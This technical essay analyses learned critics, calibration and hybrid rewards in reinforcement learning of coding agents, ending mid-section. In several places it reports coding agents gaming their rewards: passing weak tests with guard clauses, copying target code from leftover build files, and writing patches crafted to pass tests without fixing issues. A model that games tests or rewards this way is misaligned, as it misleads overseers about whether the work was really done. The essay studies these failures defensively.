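The two correct and three wrong attempts form six pairs of one correct and one wrong attempt. Critic 1 ranks all six pairs correctly, so its AUC is 1. Critic 2 scores attempt 1 above the three wrong attempts and attempt 2 below all of them, so its AUC is 3/6, or 0.5. Both critics give attempt 1 the top score, so the agent submits the same correct patch with either one. In training, however, critic 2 discourages the correct patch in attempt 2 more than any other patch and makes the wrong patch in attempt 3 more likely.

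If a critic is calibrated, 70% of the attempts it scores at 0.7 are correct. Expected calibration error, or ECE, measures the mismatch. Shum and colleagues sort the attempts into ten bins by score, compare each bin's average score with its share of correct attempts, and average the differences, weighting each bin by its number of attempts:

ECE = Σ (n_m / n) · |share correct in bin m − average score in bin m|

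Suppose a critic scores 60 attempts at about 0.9, and 45 of them (75%) are correct. It scores another 40 at about 0.2, and 12 of those (30%) are correct. The differences between the score and the fraction correct are 0.15 and 0.10, so the ECE is 0.6 · 0.15 + 0.4 · 0.10 = 0.13. By this measure, A's scores were off by about 8 percentage points on average, and B's by 21.

### Reversed pairs

In the appendix that compares a critic's updates with those from true labels, Shum and colleagues argue that whenever a wrong attempt scores above a correct one, the pair pushes the policy in the wrong direction, so the share of bad pushes is 1 − AUC. As they write it, the argument puts a "greater than" sign between two gradients, which are vectors and have no such order. The idea survives in a different form, though. Let g_i be the gradient for attempt i, the direction in which to change the policy's weights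 to make that attempt more likely. For n attempts at one issue,

Σ (r_i − mean(r)) · g_i = (1/n) · Σ (r_i − r_j) · (g_i − g_j)

where the sum on the right runs over all pairs of attempts. The left side is the group-normalized update before the division by the standard deviation. The right side shows that each pair pushes the policy toward the attempt with the higher score and away from the other, in proportion to the gap between the scores. If the wrong attempt has the higher score, the push is in the wrong direction. Going by the reported AUCs, A reverses 23.6% of pairs and B reverses 33.1%, about 40% more.

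AUC ignores the size of the gaps between scores, so a pair reversed by 0.01 counts as much as one reversed by 0.9. More seriously, this AUC, like that of OpenHands' critic, pools attempts at different issues. The pool holds 16,000 attempts, 32 at each of 500 issues, so at most one in 500 of its correct-incorrect pairs are attempts at the same issue. The reported AUC therefore measures almost entirely whether a success on one issue scores above a failure on another, a comparison that group-normalized training never uses.

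Other results in the same paper suggest that this matters in practice. On attempts by the larger agent Qwen3-Coder-Max, the critic released with another coding agent, DeepSWE, had an AUC of 0.740, and one of Shum and colleagues' experimental critics had an AUC of 0.738. Using the DeepSWE critic to choose among 32 attempts gave a solve rate of 66.2%, slightly worse than the 67.0% of a single attempt, while the experimental critic reached 70.6%. Two critics with nearly the same pooled AUC can differ a lot in how well they compare attempts at one issue.

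Some evidence suggests that B was worse at these comparisons. Shum and colleagues plotted both critics' scores for 32 attempts at each of eight randomly chosen issues. A mostly gave high scores to successes and low scores to failures, while B's scores for the two overlapped, and B scored some failures too high. This fits critic 2 in the invented table, which chooses a good top patch but ranks the rest badly. But eight issues are a small sample, and an AUC calculated within each issue would be more convincing.

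The appendix also argues that a wrong attempt with the top score dominates the update, but this can't explain the difference between A and B, since they selected patches almost equally well. Such an attempt gets the largest advantage, but its score may be only a hundredth of a point above the next attempt's. And if every attempt at an issue fails, the top-scoring one is wrong no matter how good the critic is.

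### Calibrated scores can teach nothing

Shum and colleagues make a stronger claim about calibration: that if a critic is perfectly calibrated, the expected update from its scores equals the expected update from the true labels. This does not follow. Imagine an agent that solves 30% of its issues and a critic that gives every attempt a score of 0.3. The critic is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of 0, but the expected update is

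E[0.3 · ∇ log π] = 0.3 · Σ π · ∇ log π = 0.3 · ∇ Σ π = 0

because the probabilities always add up to 1 and their sum can't change. The true labels would give a useful update, while this critic gives none.

The mistake becomes visible when the difference between the two updates is written out in full. With c = 1 for a correct attempt and c = 0 for an incorrect one, it is

E[(r − c) · g] = E[(r − E[c|r]) · g] + E[(E[c|r] − c) · g]

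E[c|r] is the actual success rate among attempts with score r. Calibration makes the first term zero. The appendix leaves out the second term, which is zero only if correct and incorrect attempts with the same score push the policy in the same direction on average. Suppose a critic scores 100 attempts at 0.7. Fifty are real fixes, all correct, and 50 are guard clauses, 20 of which happen to be correct. The critic is calibrated, since 70 of the 100 attempts are correct. But the policy gets the same reward for a guard clause as for a real fix, so training on that reward doesn't favor real fixes.

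A critic with good AUC can fail this way too. Suppose an agent solves half of its issues 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, and a critic's scores depend only on how hard the issue is. It scores every attempt at an easy issue 0.9 and every attempt at a hard one 0.1, so its ECE is 0. A random correct attempt comes from an easy issue with probability 0.9, and a random incorrect attempt comes from a hard issue with probability 0.9. The correct attempt therefore scores higher with probability 0.81 and ties with probability 0.18, which gives an AUC of 0.90. This critic beats A on both measures, but it gives all attempts at the same issue the same score, so every advantage is zero. Best-of-n selection would reveal the problem, because choosing with this critic is no better than choosing at random.

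A real critic of this kind would also give slightly different scores to attempts at the same issue, and group normalization would amplify that noise.

The spread of scores matters as well as their order. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove a lower bound on the time a policy needs to raise its expected reward by a given amount. The bound is inversely proportional to the cube root of the reward's variance, so reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes the minimum time 10 times as long. This variance is measured across the outputs that the current policy is likely to produce for the same prompt. Even a reward model that ranks outputs perfectly can therefore train a policy very slowly if it scores those outputs almost the same.

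Razin and colleagues tested this by training a 2.8-billion-parameter text model with several reward models. They made one by compressing the differences in the true reward, so it ranked answers perfectly but its scores had little spread. Over six passes through the data, training with it raised the true reward more slowly than training with less accurate models, including one that ranked only 66% of the policy's own answers correctly. For best-of-n selection, however, they prove that a perfect ranking is always optimal. Their main experiments did not divide by the group's standard deviation. With that division, compressing the scores evenly leaves the advantages unchanged, so in a setup like Shum and colleagues' the danger is mainly that noise outweighs small real differences.

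### Miscalibration can be harmless

Shum and colleagues also claim that miscalibration always increases the variance of the updates and so makes training less stable. They split each update into a calibrated part and an error, but the variance of the sum includes a covariance term, which has the wrong sign in their formula. If that term is negative enough, the total variance falls. For example, a critic that gives every attempt half its calibrated score is badly miscalibrated, but it halves each update and so reduces the variance to a quarter.

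To compute group-normalized advantages, the trainer subtracts the mean score and divides by the standard deviation, so halving every score or adding the same amount to each doesn't change the advantages. Miscalibration therefore affects such training only if it changes the relative gaps between the scores of attempts at the same issue.

Much of a critic's ECE may come from a mismatch that has little to do with those gaps. In another experiment, Shum and colleagues kept the amount of training data fixed and varied only the ratio of successes to failures. These are the results on attempts by Qwen3-Coder-Max:

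| Successes to failures | Share of successes | AUC | ECE | Solve rate, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2:1 | 67% | 0.755 | 0.121 | 71.0% |
| 1:1 | 50% | 0.734 | 0.157 | 70.2% |
| 1:2 | 33% | 0.736 | 0.371 | 69.4% |
| 1:4 | 20% | 0.742 | 0.299 | 71.8% |
| 1:8 | 11% | 0.738 | 0.541 | 70.6% |

AUC and selection hardly change, while ECE more than quadruples. ECE probably rises because a critic learns from its training data how common success is. Qwen3-Coder-Max succeeds 67% of the time, so a critic trained on data with 11% successes will tend to score the model's attempts too low. The difference of 56 percentage points is close to the measured ECE of 0.541. This explanation accounts for most of the trend, but not for why the 1:4 critic is better calibrated than the 1:2 critic.

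Critic B also learned from four failures for every success, so part of its high ECE could come from generally scoring too low, which would do little harm in training agents. That can't explain all of it, because Shum and colleagues report that B was overconfident at some scores and underconfident at others.

The 1:1 and 1:8 critics from the ratio experiment could be used to test the effect of calibration separately from that of AUC. A and B can't, because A is better on both. The 1:1 and 1:8 critics have almost the same AUC and selection results, but their ECEs are 0.157 and 0.541. If agents trained on these two critics turned out equally good, calibration would be an unlikely explanation for B's collapse. Shum and colleagues report no training runs with them.

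### The effect of more training data

Shum and colleagues trained five critics on samples of different sizes from the same mixture of models and issue sources to see how the amount of data affects a critic.

| Training trajectories | ECE |
|---|---|
| 500 | 0.481 |
| 2,000 | 0.158 |
| 5,000 | 0.232 |
| 25,000 | 0.137 |
| 100,000 | 0.067 |

With 500 training examples, the critic's scores were nearly useless as probabilities. Its ECE was only slightly lower than the 0.5 a critic would get by scoring every attempt at 1.0 when the agent succeeds half the time. With 100,000 examples, the ECE was about a seventh as large. The critic trained on 5,000 examples was worse calibrated than the one trained on 2,000, but with only one critic for each training set size, it is hard to tell whether this is more than chance.

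Selection improved up to about 25,000 trajectories and only slightly after that, while ECE halved again between 25,000 and 100,000. The plotted scores of successes and failures also separated more clearly with more data. A developer who looked only at selection would therefore have stopped collecting data at about 25,000 trajectories. Finding out whether the further improvement helps an agent learn would take a training run with each of the five critics.

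A and B were each trained on 20,000 trajectories, so the amount of data can't explain the difference between them. The make-up of the data doesn't clearly explain it either. In later experiments on Qwen3-Coder-Max, a critic trained only on SWE-rebench had an AUC of 0.774, the 1:4 critic had 0.742, and even a critic trained only on Claude's attempts had 0.728, all well above B's 0.669. The three differences may together explain the gap, or B may have come from an unlucky training run.

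### Noise or exploitation

The comparison of A and B rests on one training curve per critic. Shum and colleagues report no repeated runs or error bars for reinforcement learning, although they averaged five random draws when measuring selection among fewer than 32 attempts. Reinforcement learning on long trajectories can become unstable for many reasons, so a single collapse could partly be bad luck.

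Results from a third critic make this less likely. Shum and colleagues trained it on 5,000 of Claude's trajectories from SWE-rebench, with twice as many failures as successes. They describe it as comparable in selection but worse in AUC and calibration. An agent trained on it solved 12.0% of the issues in SWE-bench Live, a benchmark of recent issues, compared with 20.4% for an agent trained on the finished SWE-RM. Poor results with two weak critics are better evidence than poor results with one, but the paper doesn't report the third critic's AUC or ECE, and that critic differs from SWE-RM in both the amount and mixture of its training data.

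Another uncertainty is that Shum and colleagues measured calibration on attempts by Qwen3-Coder-Max, a much stronger model than the policy they trained. Razin and colleagues' experiments suggest that measurements on another model's answers can be misleading. A reward model trained entirely on other models' answers ranked 76.2% of such answers correctly but only 58.7% of the policy's own. One trained entirely on the policy's answers ranked 63.0% of other models' answers correctly and 66.0% of the policy's own. They found that reward models with high accuracy on other models' answers but low accuracy on the policy's trained policies poorly and tended to cause reward hacking. B, trained only on Claude's attempts, may have had the same weakness. Even measurements on the policy's own attempts would apply only to the start of training.

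Shum and colleagues describe B's scores as noisy and misleading, but they don't examine whether the agent learned to exploit a specific error. If it did, B's average score should have risen while the solve rate fell, and the later patches should share some feature that B overrated. If noise had damaged the policy, the score would more likely have stalled or fallen with the solve rate. However, the paper shows only the solve rate for A and B.

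In a controlled experiment on a simpler task, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained two language models on sums of decimal numbers. With a correct verifier, accuracy rose from about 20% to 90%. Adding random errors to the verifier at rates of 20% to 50% slowed learning but made little difference to final accuracy. When the verifier instead accepted every answer containing the word "python", the models learned to write Python code and make up its output, and accuracy fell to nearly zero. When it accepted every answer containing "Certainly", they learned to open with that word but mostly continued to reason correctly, so accuracy stopped improving early but did not collapse.

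Egashira and colleagues attribute the difference to whether the behaviour associated with an error helps or hurts the task. They repeated the experiment with various three-token phrases and compared the quality of pre-training answers containing each phrase with that of other answers to the same problem. Rewarding a phrase that was common in worse-than-average answers led to collapse, while rewarding one common in better-than-average answers led to a plateau. Rare phrases from bad answers usually faded. Rewarding guard clauses would therefore risk collapse if the policy writes them often and they are usually wrong.

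These results suggest that a systematic error could plausibly have caused B's collapse, since B still ranked pairs better than chance and random errors alone should mainly have slowed the agent's learning. They don't prove it did, because the arithmetic verifier gave only rewards of 0 or 1 for short answers, while B gave graded scores to long trajectories, where group normalization can magnify small errors.

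The arithmetic experiments also show why a critic's error rate before training is a poor guide to training results. In one, the verifier accepted wrong answers within a certain distance above or below the right one. Egashira and colleagues then restricted this to one side, which halved the range of wrong answers that earned a reward. The change lowered the initial false-positive rate but made the final results worse, probably because the one-sided reward taught the models to overestimate or underestimate. AUC and ECE are similar averages, so they would not reveal such a pattern either.

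Egashira and colleagues also tried to fix this by replacing the faulty verifier with a correct one at regular intervals. Using the correct verifier at one step in ten was enough for models that had plateaued to continue learning. In the case that collapsed, this only delayed the decline, and preventing it required the correct verifier at every other step. In most cases, the models kept producing the feature that the faulty verifier rewarded but combined it with correct reasoning. The faulty verifier then gave every answer the same reward, so the models learned only from the steps that used the correct one.

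## Adding the critic's score to the test result

When an issue has tests, a trainer can combine the test result and the critic's score into a hybrid reward for every attempt. This differs from the setup of Egashira and colleagues, who switched between a faulty verifier and a correct one from step to step. Shum and colleagues added SWE-RM's score to the test result, and the agent trained on the sum did better than agents trained on either signal alone.

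### Four rewards compared

Four agents started from the same model and trained for about 100 steps, each with a different reward: the test result, SWE-RM's score, the sum of the two, or the score of the poorly calibrated critic trained on 5,000 trajectories. Each agent then made one attempt at every SWE-bench Verified issue. The agent trained on the sum solved 54.8% of the issues, and the agent trained on the test result alone solved 51.8%.

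Shum and colleagues give no final figures on this benchmark for the other two agents. They report that the agent trained only on SWE-RM's score improved faster at first but finished weaker, probably because some scores were wrong. The agent trained only on tests improved slowly and levelled off early, which they attribute to the sparse pass-or-fail signal and to faulty tests.

They also tested all four agents on other benchmarks. SWE-bench Multilingual and Multi-SWE-bench cover several programming languages, and Terminal Bench consists of command-line tasks.

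| Reward in training | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench mini | Terminal Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | 22.4% | 35.7% | 20.0% | 32.5% |
| SWE-RM's score only | 20.4% | 33.0% | 18.8% | 31.3% |
| Tests only | 20.0% | 33.3% | 18.5% | 30.0% |
| Poorly calibrated critic | 12.0% | 21.0% | 10.0% | 15.0% |

Using a good critic alone worked about as well here as using tests alone, and a bad critic did far worse than either. The hybrid's lead is less certain. On SWE-bench Verified it was three points, or 15 of the 500 issues. If two equally good agents got different results on 100 of those issues, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 10. The hybrid agent also came first on the other four benchmarks, which makes luck in testing a less likely explanation. But each reward was used in only one training run, so the lead could still come from luck in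 training.

The hybrid reward also differs from the tests-only reward in a second way. With s as the critic's score, it is

r = 1 + s, if the patch resolves the issue

r = s, if the agent finished but did not resolve the issue

r = −0.5 + s, if the agent did not finish

Shum and colleagues describe the tests-only reward as 0 or 1, apparently without the half-point penalty for not finishing. Some of the three points may therefore come from the agent learning to finish its work. A run with the penalty but without the critic would show whether they do.

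### What the sum guarantees

Because s lies between 0 and 1, a resolved attempt earns between 1 and 2, a finished attempt that fails earns between 0 and 1, and an unfinished attempt earns between −0.5 and 0.5. A failed attempt therefore can't score above one that passes the tests, however wrong the critic is.

An unfinished attempt earns more than a finished failure whenever the critic scores it more than 0.5 higher. For example, an unfinished attempt with s = 0.9 earns 0.4, while a finished failure with s = 0.2 earns 0.2. The higher reward may be deserved if the agent ran out of turns just before completing a good fix. But Shum and colleagues discarded incomplete trajectories when assembling the critic's training data, so its scores for unfinished attempts are largely extrapolations.

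The guarantee covers the order of the rewards, but the policy learns from advantages, and the critic can change their sign. Suppose seven of eight attempts pass the tests, and the critic dislikes one of the seven:

| Attempts | Tests | Critic's score | Hybrid reward | Advantage, tests only | Advantage, hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | Pass | 0.9 | 1.9 | +0.38 | +0.55 |
| 7 | Pass | 0.1 | 1.1 | +0.38 | −1.05 |
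| 8 | Fail | 0.5 | 0.5 | −2.65 | −2.25 |

Attempt 7 still ranks above the failure, but training now makes it less likely. This corrects the test's error if the attempt is a guard clause that got past a weak test, but it trains the policy to avoid a correct fix if the attempt is one written in an unusual style. The reverse can happen in a group with only one pass, where a failed attempt with a high critic score can get a positive advantage.

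### When every attempt gets the same test result

The tests have no influence at all on a group in which every attempt fails. Suppose eight finished attempts fail, and the critic gives seven of them 0.10 and the last one 0.20. The mean is 0.1125 and the population standard deviation is about 0.0331, so the last attempt's advantage is

(0.20 − 0.1125) / 0.0331 ≈ 2.65 = √7

A single real success among seven equal failures gets exactly the same advantage, because the advantage doesn't depend on the size of the gap between the scores. If one of n attempts scores δ above the others, which are all equal, it lies δ(n − 1)/n above the mean, and the standard deviation is δ√(n − 1)/n. Dividing the first by the second gives an advantage of √(n − 1). With the 16 attempts per issue that Shum and colleagues used, the advantage would be √15, or about 3.87.

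Giving the critic a smaller weight limits its influence only in groups where the test results differ. When they are all the same, adding 0.01s instead of s shrinks both the gaps between rewards and the standard deviation by a factor of 100, so the advantages don't change. Skipping the division by the standard deviation does help, because the last attempt's advantage would then be 0.0875, a tenth of the 0.875 that a lone success would get.

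The same arithmetic applies when every attempt passes, because subtracting the mean cancels the 1 added to every score. The critic's scores therefore determine the whole update for any group of finished attempts with identical test results. Normalization also gives these groups as much weight as any other group, since the squared advantages in every group add up to the number of attempts.

Groups in which every attempt gets the same test result can be very common. *Maco-RL* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that trains one agent on several kinds of task at once. Before training, a model made eight attempts at each of 4,772 usable code-repair issues, failing all eight on 3,157 issues and solving all eight on 349. With a hybrid reward, the critic's score alone would have determined the update for these issues, 73% of the total, apart from any penalty for unfinished attempts.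 Shum and colleagues filtered out issues that were too easy or too hard, which makes such groups less common. Making more attempts per issue also helps. A policy that succeeds 10% of the time fails all 8 attempts in 43% of groups, but all 16 in only 19%. As training continues, however, moderately hard issues become easy, and more groups consist entirely of passes.

The extra signal may be what makes the hybrid reward effective, since tests alone provide no training signal in these groups. How well it guides training depends on how well the critic ranks failures against each other. The critic wasn't trained to do that, because every failure had the same label, NO. AUC doesn't measure it either, because AUC only compares successes with failures. The critic will tend to prefer the failure that looks most like a success, which could be a fix that is one line short or the guard clause with the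 sensible comment. Shum and colleagues also removed issues without a single successful attempt from the critic's training data, so its scores are least well founded on the issues where the tests provide no signal.

Zhang and colleagues train a code-repair agent without a critic, using tests alone as the reward. They reserve about a fifth of the attempts for issues that the agent has never solved. Most of the rest go to issues that it solves occasionally, where the test reward differs between attempts. On feature-development tasks, the agent trained this way passed 42.9% of the benchmark's tests after 25 steps, against 39.8% with uniform sampling. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −2.2 to 8.5 points, so the benefit is uncertain. The agent also solved more of the previously unsolved tasks with uniform sampling, 33 against 15.

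### Gates that can only remove reward

Another way to combine a model's opinion with tests is to let the model veto a pass but never reward a failure. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes this arrangement for Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters that the company trained on more than 100 million attempts over four weeks. When a patch passed the tests, a judge read the submitted code and the tests and looked for signs of reward hacking. If it concluded that the patch had cheated successfully, the reward became zero. With t = 1 for a pass and h = 1 for a detected hack, the correctness reward is

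r = t · (1 − h)

This makes the test result a gate, so a patch that fails the tests gets zero reward however highly the critic scores it. The all-fail group from the example therefore produces no update.

| Test results in the group | Sum | Gate |
|---|---|---|
| All fail | The critic decides the update | No update |
| Some pass | Passes rank first, but the critic can change the sign of an advantage | The judge can turn a pass into a failure |
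| All pass | The critic decides the update | An update only if the judge rejects some of the patches |

The gate also limits what the policy can gain by fooling the judge. A hack that escapes detection earns only what the tests alone would have given it. When the critic's score is added to the test result, the policy can always gain a little by raising that score, even on patches that already pass.

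False alarms are the gate's main risk. If eight correct patches pass the tests and the judge wrongly rejects one, that patch's group-normalized advantage is −2.65, the same size as the false bonus in the all-fail example. The policy then learns to avoid whatever triggered the rejection. This does little harm if the trigger is an odd variable name, but more if it is a legitimate technique that resembles cheating, such as a special case for one input that the issue requires.

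A gate adds no information when every attempt fails, so it doesn't solve the sparse-reward problem that led Shum and colleagues to add a critic. Reflection AI instead removed tasks on which all or nearly all attempts earned the same reward. When no attempt in a group succeeded, it used judges to find out whether the task was truly hard, badly described or broken. It didn't use their verdicts as rewards, so a wrong verdict could lead it to discard a good task but wouldn't reinforce a bad patch.

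Reflection AI reports that Beam's evaluation results kept improving throughout the run. This is weak evidence that the gate worked, because the company also ran the tests in a separate environment, deleted later commits from the repositories and filtered several million tasks down to nearly one million. In describing the gate, the company does not report the judge's error rate or compare the results with those of a run without the gate.

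### A permissive grader

In Maco-RL, a language model's lenient grading contributed to a breakdown in training on office tasks, such as managing e-mail and scheduled jobs, rather than on code repair. The reward for the office tasks combined programmed checks, the final state of the simulated office and the model's verdicts. Any score of at least 0.70 counted as 1.0, so an attempt with considerable faults could still receive the full reward.

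The agent made more and more malformed tool calls, which the software rejects without running them. At step 93, one attempt earned the full reward even though the software had rejected 90 of its calls over 144 turns. By step 95, all 256 office attempts used in training contained rejected calls, and rejections affected 94% of turns. The agent could no longer do the work, and its reward collapsed.

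Zhang and colleagues changed the grading so that only successful tool calls counted toward completion, and an action that the agent merely claimed to have taken earned nothing. They went through three restarts:

| Restarted from | Change | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Step 70 | 0.1 deducted for each format error, down to a minimum of zero | Performance degraded again at step 146 |
| Step 130 | Shorter responses and at most 50 turns instead of 150 | Reward collapsed at step 187 |
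| Step 170 | First malformed call ends the attempt with zero reward | Stable through step 270 |

Unlike in ordinary overoptimization, the proxy reward fell too. The grader probably penalized malformed calls too little, rather than rewarding them directly, so they spread until they made the tasks impossible.

Zhang and colleagues blame the grading, but their results suggest there were other causes too. The first penalty would have reduced the reward of the attempt with 90 rejections to zero, but training still degraded 76 steps after that restart. In a later experiment, with penalties for malformed calls in place, the office reward again fell to zero when each update used only one kind of task, but stayed stable when every update mixed all four kinds. Zhang and colleagues suggest that updates on other tasks had changed how the agent used its tools. Stricter checks on what the agent executed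 were one of several repairs, and the restarts don't show how much each contributed.

### Tests make mistakes too

Under both the sum and the gate, a patch can earn full reward only if it passes the tests. This makes sense only if the tests are more reliable than the critic. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, measured how often incorrect code passes tests.

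Rajan asked a language model to write patches that pass the tests without solving the issue, then compared each passing patch with the developers' fix on a range of inputs. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a passing patch that behaved differently from the fix for 11 of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks, or 22.4%. The first version of the audit, from June 2026, reported 28.6%, but on three tasks the supposed exploits were the developers' fix itself. The stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on 57.8% of the tasks, averaged over three runs. Different behavior isn't always wrong, and the difference involved an input mentioned in the issue on only 21.8% of tasks. The attacking model also saw part of the developers' fix, which an agent in training would not see. Without it, the success rate fell from 57.8% to 32.0%.

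These rates describe what a determined attacker can find. Ordinary agents exploit tests much less often. Rajan examined the trajectories used to train SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding agent whose developers had kept only attempts that passed the tests. Of the 873 patches Rajan ran beside the reference fix, 19.4% gave a different answer from it on a case described in the issue. A model classified 6.9% of the 873 as wrong fixes and the rest of the differences as harmless or unclear, but no person checked its classifications. The share of wrong fixes ranges from 6.4% to 10.5% depending on how the reviews by different models are combined. The same procedure, again with no human check, gave 5.4% for the training data of Jain and colleagues' R2E-Gym agent and 2.3% for a sample of NVIDIA's Open-SWE-Traces.

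Reinforcement learning can move an agent from the lower rates toward the higher ones, because it reinforces whatever passes the tests. Zhang and colleagues saw this in an early run on their feature-development tasks, where the agent recovered the target code from build folders and other leftover copies in 12% of all attempts and 43% of the rewarded ones. A critic that judges only correctness would not penalize this, since the copied code is correct. A judge that looks for cheating might penalize it, but Zhang and colleagues removed the copies instead.

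Tests also reject correct work. Rajan cites an OpenAI audit of 138 hard SWE-bench Verified tasks, which found that at least 59.4% of them have tests that reject correct solutions. A gate cannot correct this error, because it uses the critic's score only for patches that pass the tests. A sum can reduce the error's effect. Suppose the tests reject a correct patch that the critic scores at 0.95 and accept a wrong one that it scores at 0.10, while six other attempts fail with scores of 0.10. The rewards are 0.95 for the correct patch, 1.10 for the wrong one and 0.10 for each of the other six. The correct patch gets an advantage of +1.54, compared with −0.38 from tests alone. The wrong patch still gets more, +1.91, because the sum never reverses the order set by the tests.

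### Which test errors a critic can correct

A critic trained on test results can correct some of them, because it learns what usually passes and can't memorize every quirk of the tests. Consider 100 similar, correct patches, five of which fail because their tests require a particular error message. If the critic can't tell from the patch and the issue which five will fail, its best score for each patch is about 0.95. The five rejected patches then score close to 1, as correct patches should. Shum and colleagues expect this effect to offset the noise in their labels.

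The effect disappears when many tests have the same flaw and the critic can recognize the patches that benefit. Suppose the training data contain 100 guard clauses written in response to crash reports. Thirty are correct, but 80 pass because most of the tests only check that nothing crashes. The critic learns to score guard clauses at about 0.80, and more data of the same kind will only reinforce that score. When a wrong guard clause passes, the same flaw in the tests has raised both scores, so adding them gives the patch more reward than either would alone.

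The wrong fixes that Rajan found include both kinds of error. In two of the nine from NVIDIA's data, the tests checked only unrelated work from the same pull request, so a patch that ignored the issue passed. A critic would easily detect that. The other seven were partial fixes or introduced new faults. If many tests miss the same kind of flaw, a critic trained on their results will learn to miss it too. Shum and colleagues trained their critics partly on issues from SWE-smith and R2E-Gym, two of the collections Rajan audited, so their training labels probably contain similar mistakes.

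Shum and colleagues' results don't show whether SWE-RM corrects more test errors than it repeats. SWE-bench Verified counts an issue as solved when its tests pass, so the 54.8% includes any wrong patches that the tests accept and omits correct ones that they reject. Researchers could check this directly by collecting patches that the tests are known to have wrongly accepted or rejected and seeing how the critic scores them. Rajan's confirmed wrong fixes could serve as the wrongly accepted patches.

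A judge that did not learn from test results is more likely to make different mistakes, but not necessarily fewer. Rajan asked a language model whether newly written tests would catch particular wrong patches. Of its "yes" answers, 61 could be checked by running the tests, and 30 of those were wrong. Predicting what a test will catch is a different task from spotting a hack in a patch, so this error rate doesn't apply to Beam's judge.

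When the faulty test is known, replacing it is safer than relying on a critic to compensate for it. For 290 of 324 wrong fixes in the SWE-agent-LM data, Rajan's system wrote a new test that the reference fix passes and the wrong fix fails. The system had to run every candidate test to find these, because in an earlier trial the developers' own fix failed 62% of the model-written tests that gave a clear result.

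## Reward models as the only reward on contest programs

A hybrid reward still needs tests, and many tasks have none. In *CODESCALER*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied replacing the tests completely with a critic. They trained the same models on the same problems, using either tests or one of three critics, which they call reward models, as the reward.

Each problem comes from a programming contest and asks for a complete program that reads an input and prints an answer. The main training set, DeepCoder, has 24,000 problems, each with at least five tests that an official solution passes. Zhu and colleagues trained two Qwen3 base models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, for 250 steps. The models made eight attempts at each problem, and training used group-normalized advantages. The table gives the average share of correct programs across four benchmarks.

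| Reward in training | 8B model | 14B model |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 24.96% | 31.79% |
| Tests | 37.01% | 39.12% |
| SkyworkRM | 29.33% | 35.08% |
| AceCodeRM | 33.19% | 38.17% |
| CodeScaler | 38.56% | 43.35% |

Training with any of the rewards improved on the base model, but only CodeScaler, Zhu and colleagues' own reward model, did better than tests. The other two reward models fell furthest behind tests on CodeForces, the hardest benchmark, where the 8B model reached 16.4% with tests, 9.7% with AceCodeRM and 8.0% with SkyworkRM. Zhu and colleagues report no repeated training runs, so CodeScaler's 1.55-point lead over tests with the 8B model could be luck. But CodeScaler also averaged higher than tests when they trained both models on two other problem sets.

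### Learning from pairs of programs

SkyworkRM is a general-purpose reward model built from 26 million curated comparisons between answers to many kinds of request (*Skywork-Reward-V2*, 2025). CodeScaler starts from SkyworkRM's weights and continues training on 52,574 pairs of contest programs.

Zeng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) introduced AceCodeRM in *ACECODER*. They had GPT-4o-mini write short programming questions with about 20 tests each, then removed every test that a stronger model's program failed. They made about 300,000 pairs from programs written for these questions.

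All of these pairs consist of a better and a worse program for the same problem, c⁺ and c⁻. The Bradley-Terry model turns the difference between their scores into a probability that c⁺ is better:

P(c⁺ better than c⁻) = σ(r(c⁺) − r(c⁻)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Training minimizes −log P. If the better program scores 5 and the worse one 3, P is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. The loss is 0.69 if the scores are equal and 1.31 if the better program scores one point lower. Because the loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, adding 100 to the scores of all programs for a problem leaves it unchanged, so a score of 0 has no fixed meaning.

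Zhu and colleagues counted a program as better if it passed every test and as worse if it failed any. Zeng and colleagues required the better program to pass more than 80% of the tests and to lead the worse one by more than 40 percentage points. They also excluded programs that passed no tests, because many had failed only through a small syntax error or a missing package. AceCodeRM was therefore not trained on programs that fail every test, which a base model often writes early in training. Its training questions also asked for a single function, while Zhu and colleagues' problems ask for complete programs. These mismatches may explain some of its deficit.

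### The safeguards

Zhu and colleagues collected CodeScaler's pairs by training the 8B model with tests for 250 steps and keeping its attempts from after step 100. The pairs therefore resemble the programs a policy writes during reinforcement learning. Razin and colleagues found that this kind of similarity made their reward models more accurate on the policy's answers.

Zhu and colleagues then added examples that pair a problem with a program written for a different one, and always labelled that program as worse. They did this for about 30% of the data. Without these examples, a policy might learn to submit the same polished program for every problem because it scores well on all of them.

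During training, a response must pass two checks before CodeScaler scores it. It must contain a single block of code, and Python's parser must accept that code. The parser catches syntax errors such as a missing bracket, but not a misspelled variable name or the wrong algorithm. A response that fails either check receives a reward of 0.

If invalid programs get 0 and valid programs keep their raw scores, a valid program with a negative score gets less reward than an invalid one. At the start of training, 32.2% of the valid programs' raw scores were negative. Zhu and colleagues therefore replaced each raw score z with ln(1 + e^z), which is always positive and keeps the valid programs in the same order. The table shows the effect on an invented group of four attempts.

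| Attempt | Raw score | Advantage | ln(1 + e^z) | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 2.0 | +1.39 | 2.13 | +1.72 |
| Valid | −1.0 | −0.28 | 0.31 | −0.35 |
| Valid | −3.0 | −1.39 | 0.05 | −0.65 |
| Invalid | 0 (fixed) | +0.28 | 0 (fixed) | −0.71 |

With raw scores, the invalid program has a positive advantage, so training would make it more likely. The transformation ranks it last, though barely below the worst valid program. High scores hardly change. The average raw score at step 200, 8.82, is still 8.82 to two decimals after the transformation, so by then an invalid program scores far below a typical valid one.

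The transformed score has no upper limit, so it lacks the protection that bounded rewards offer against the extreme errors Kwa and colleagues studied. Group normalization partly makes up for this by capping every advantage at √7 in a group of eight attempts.

### What the safeguards contributed

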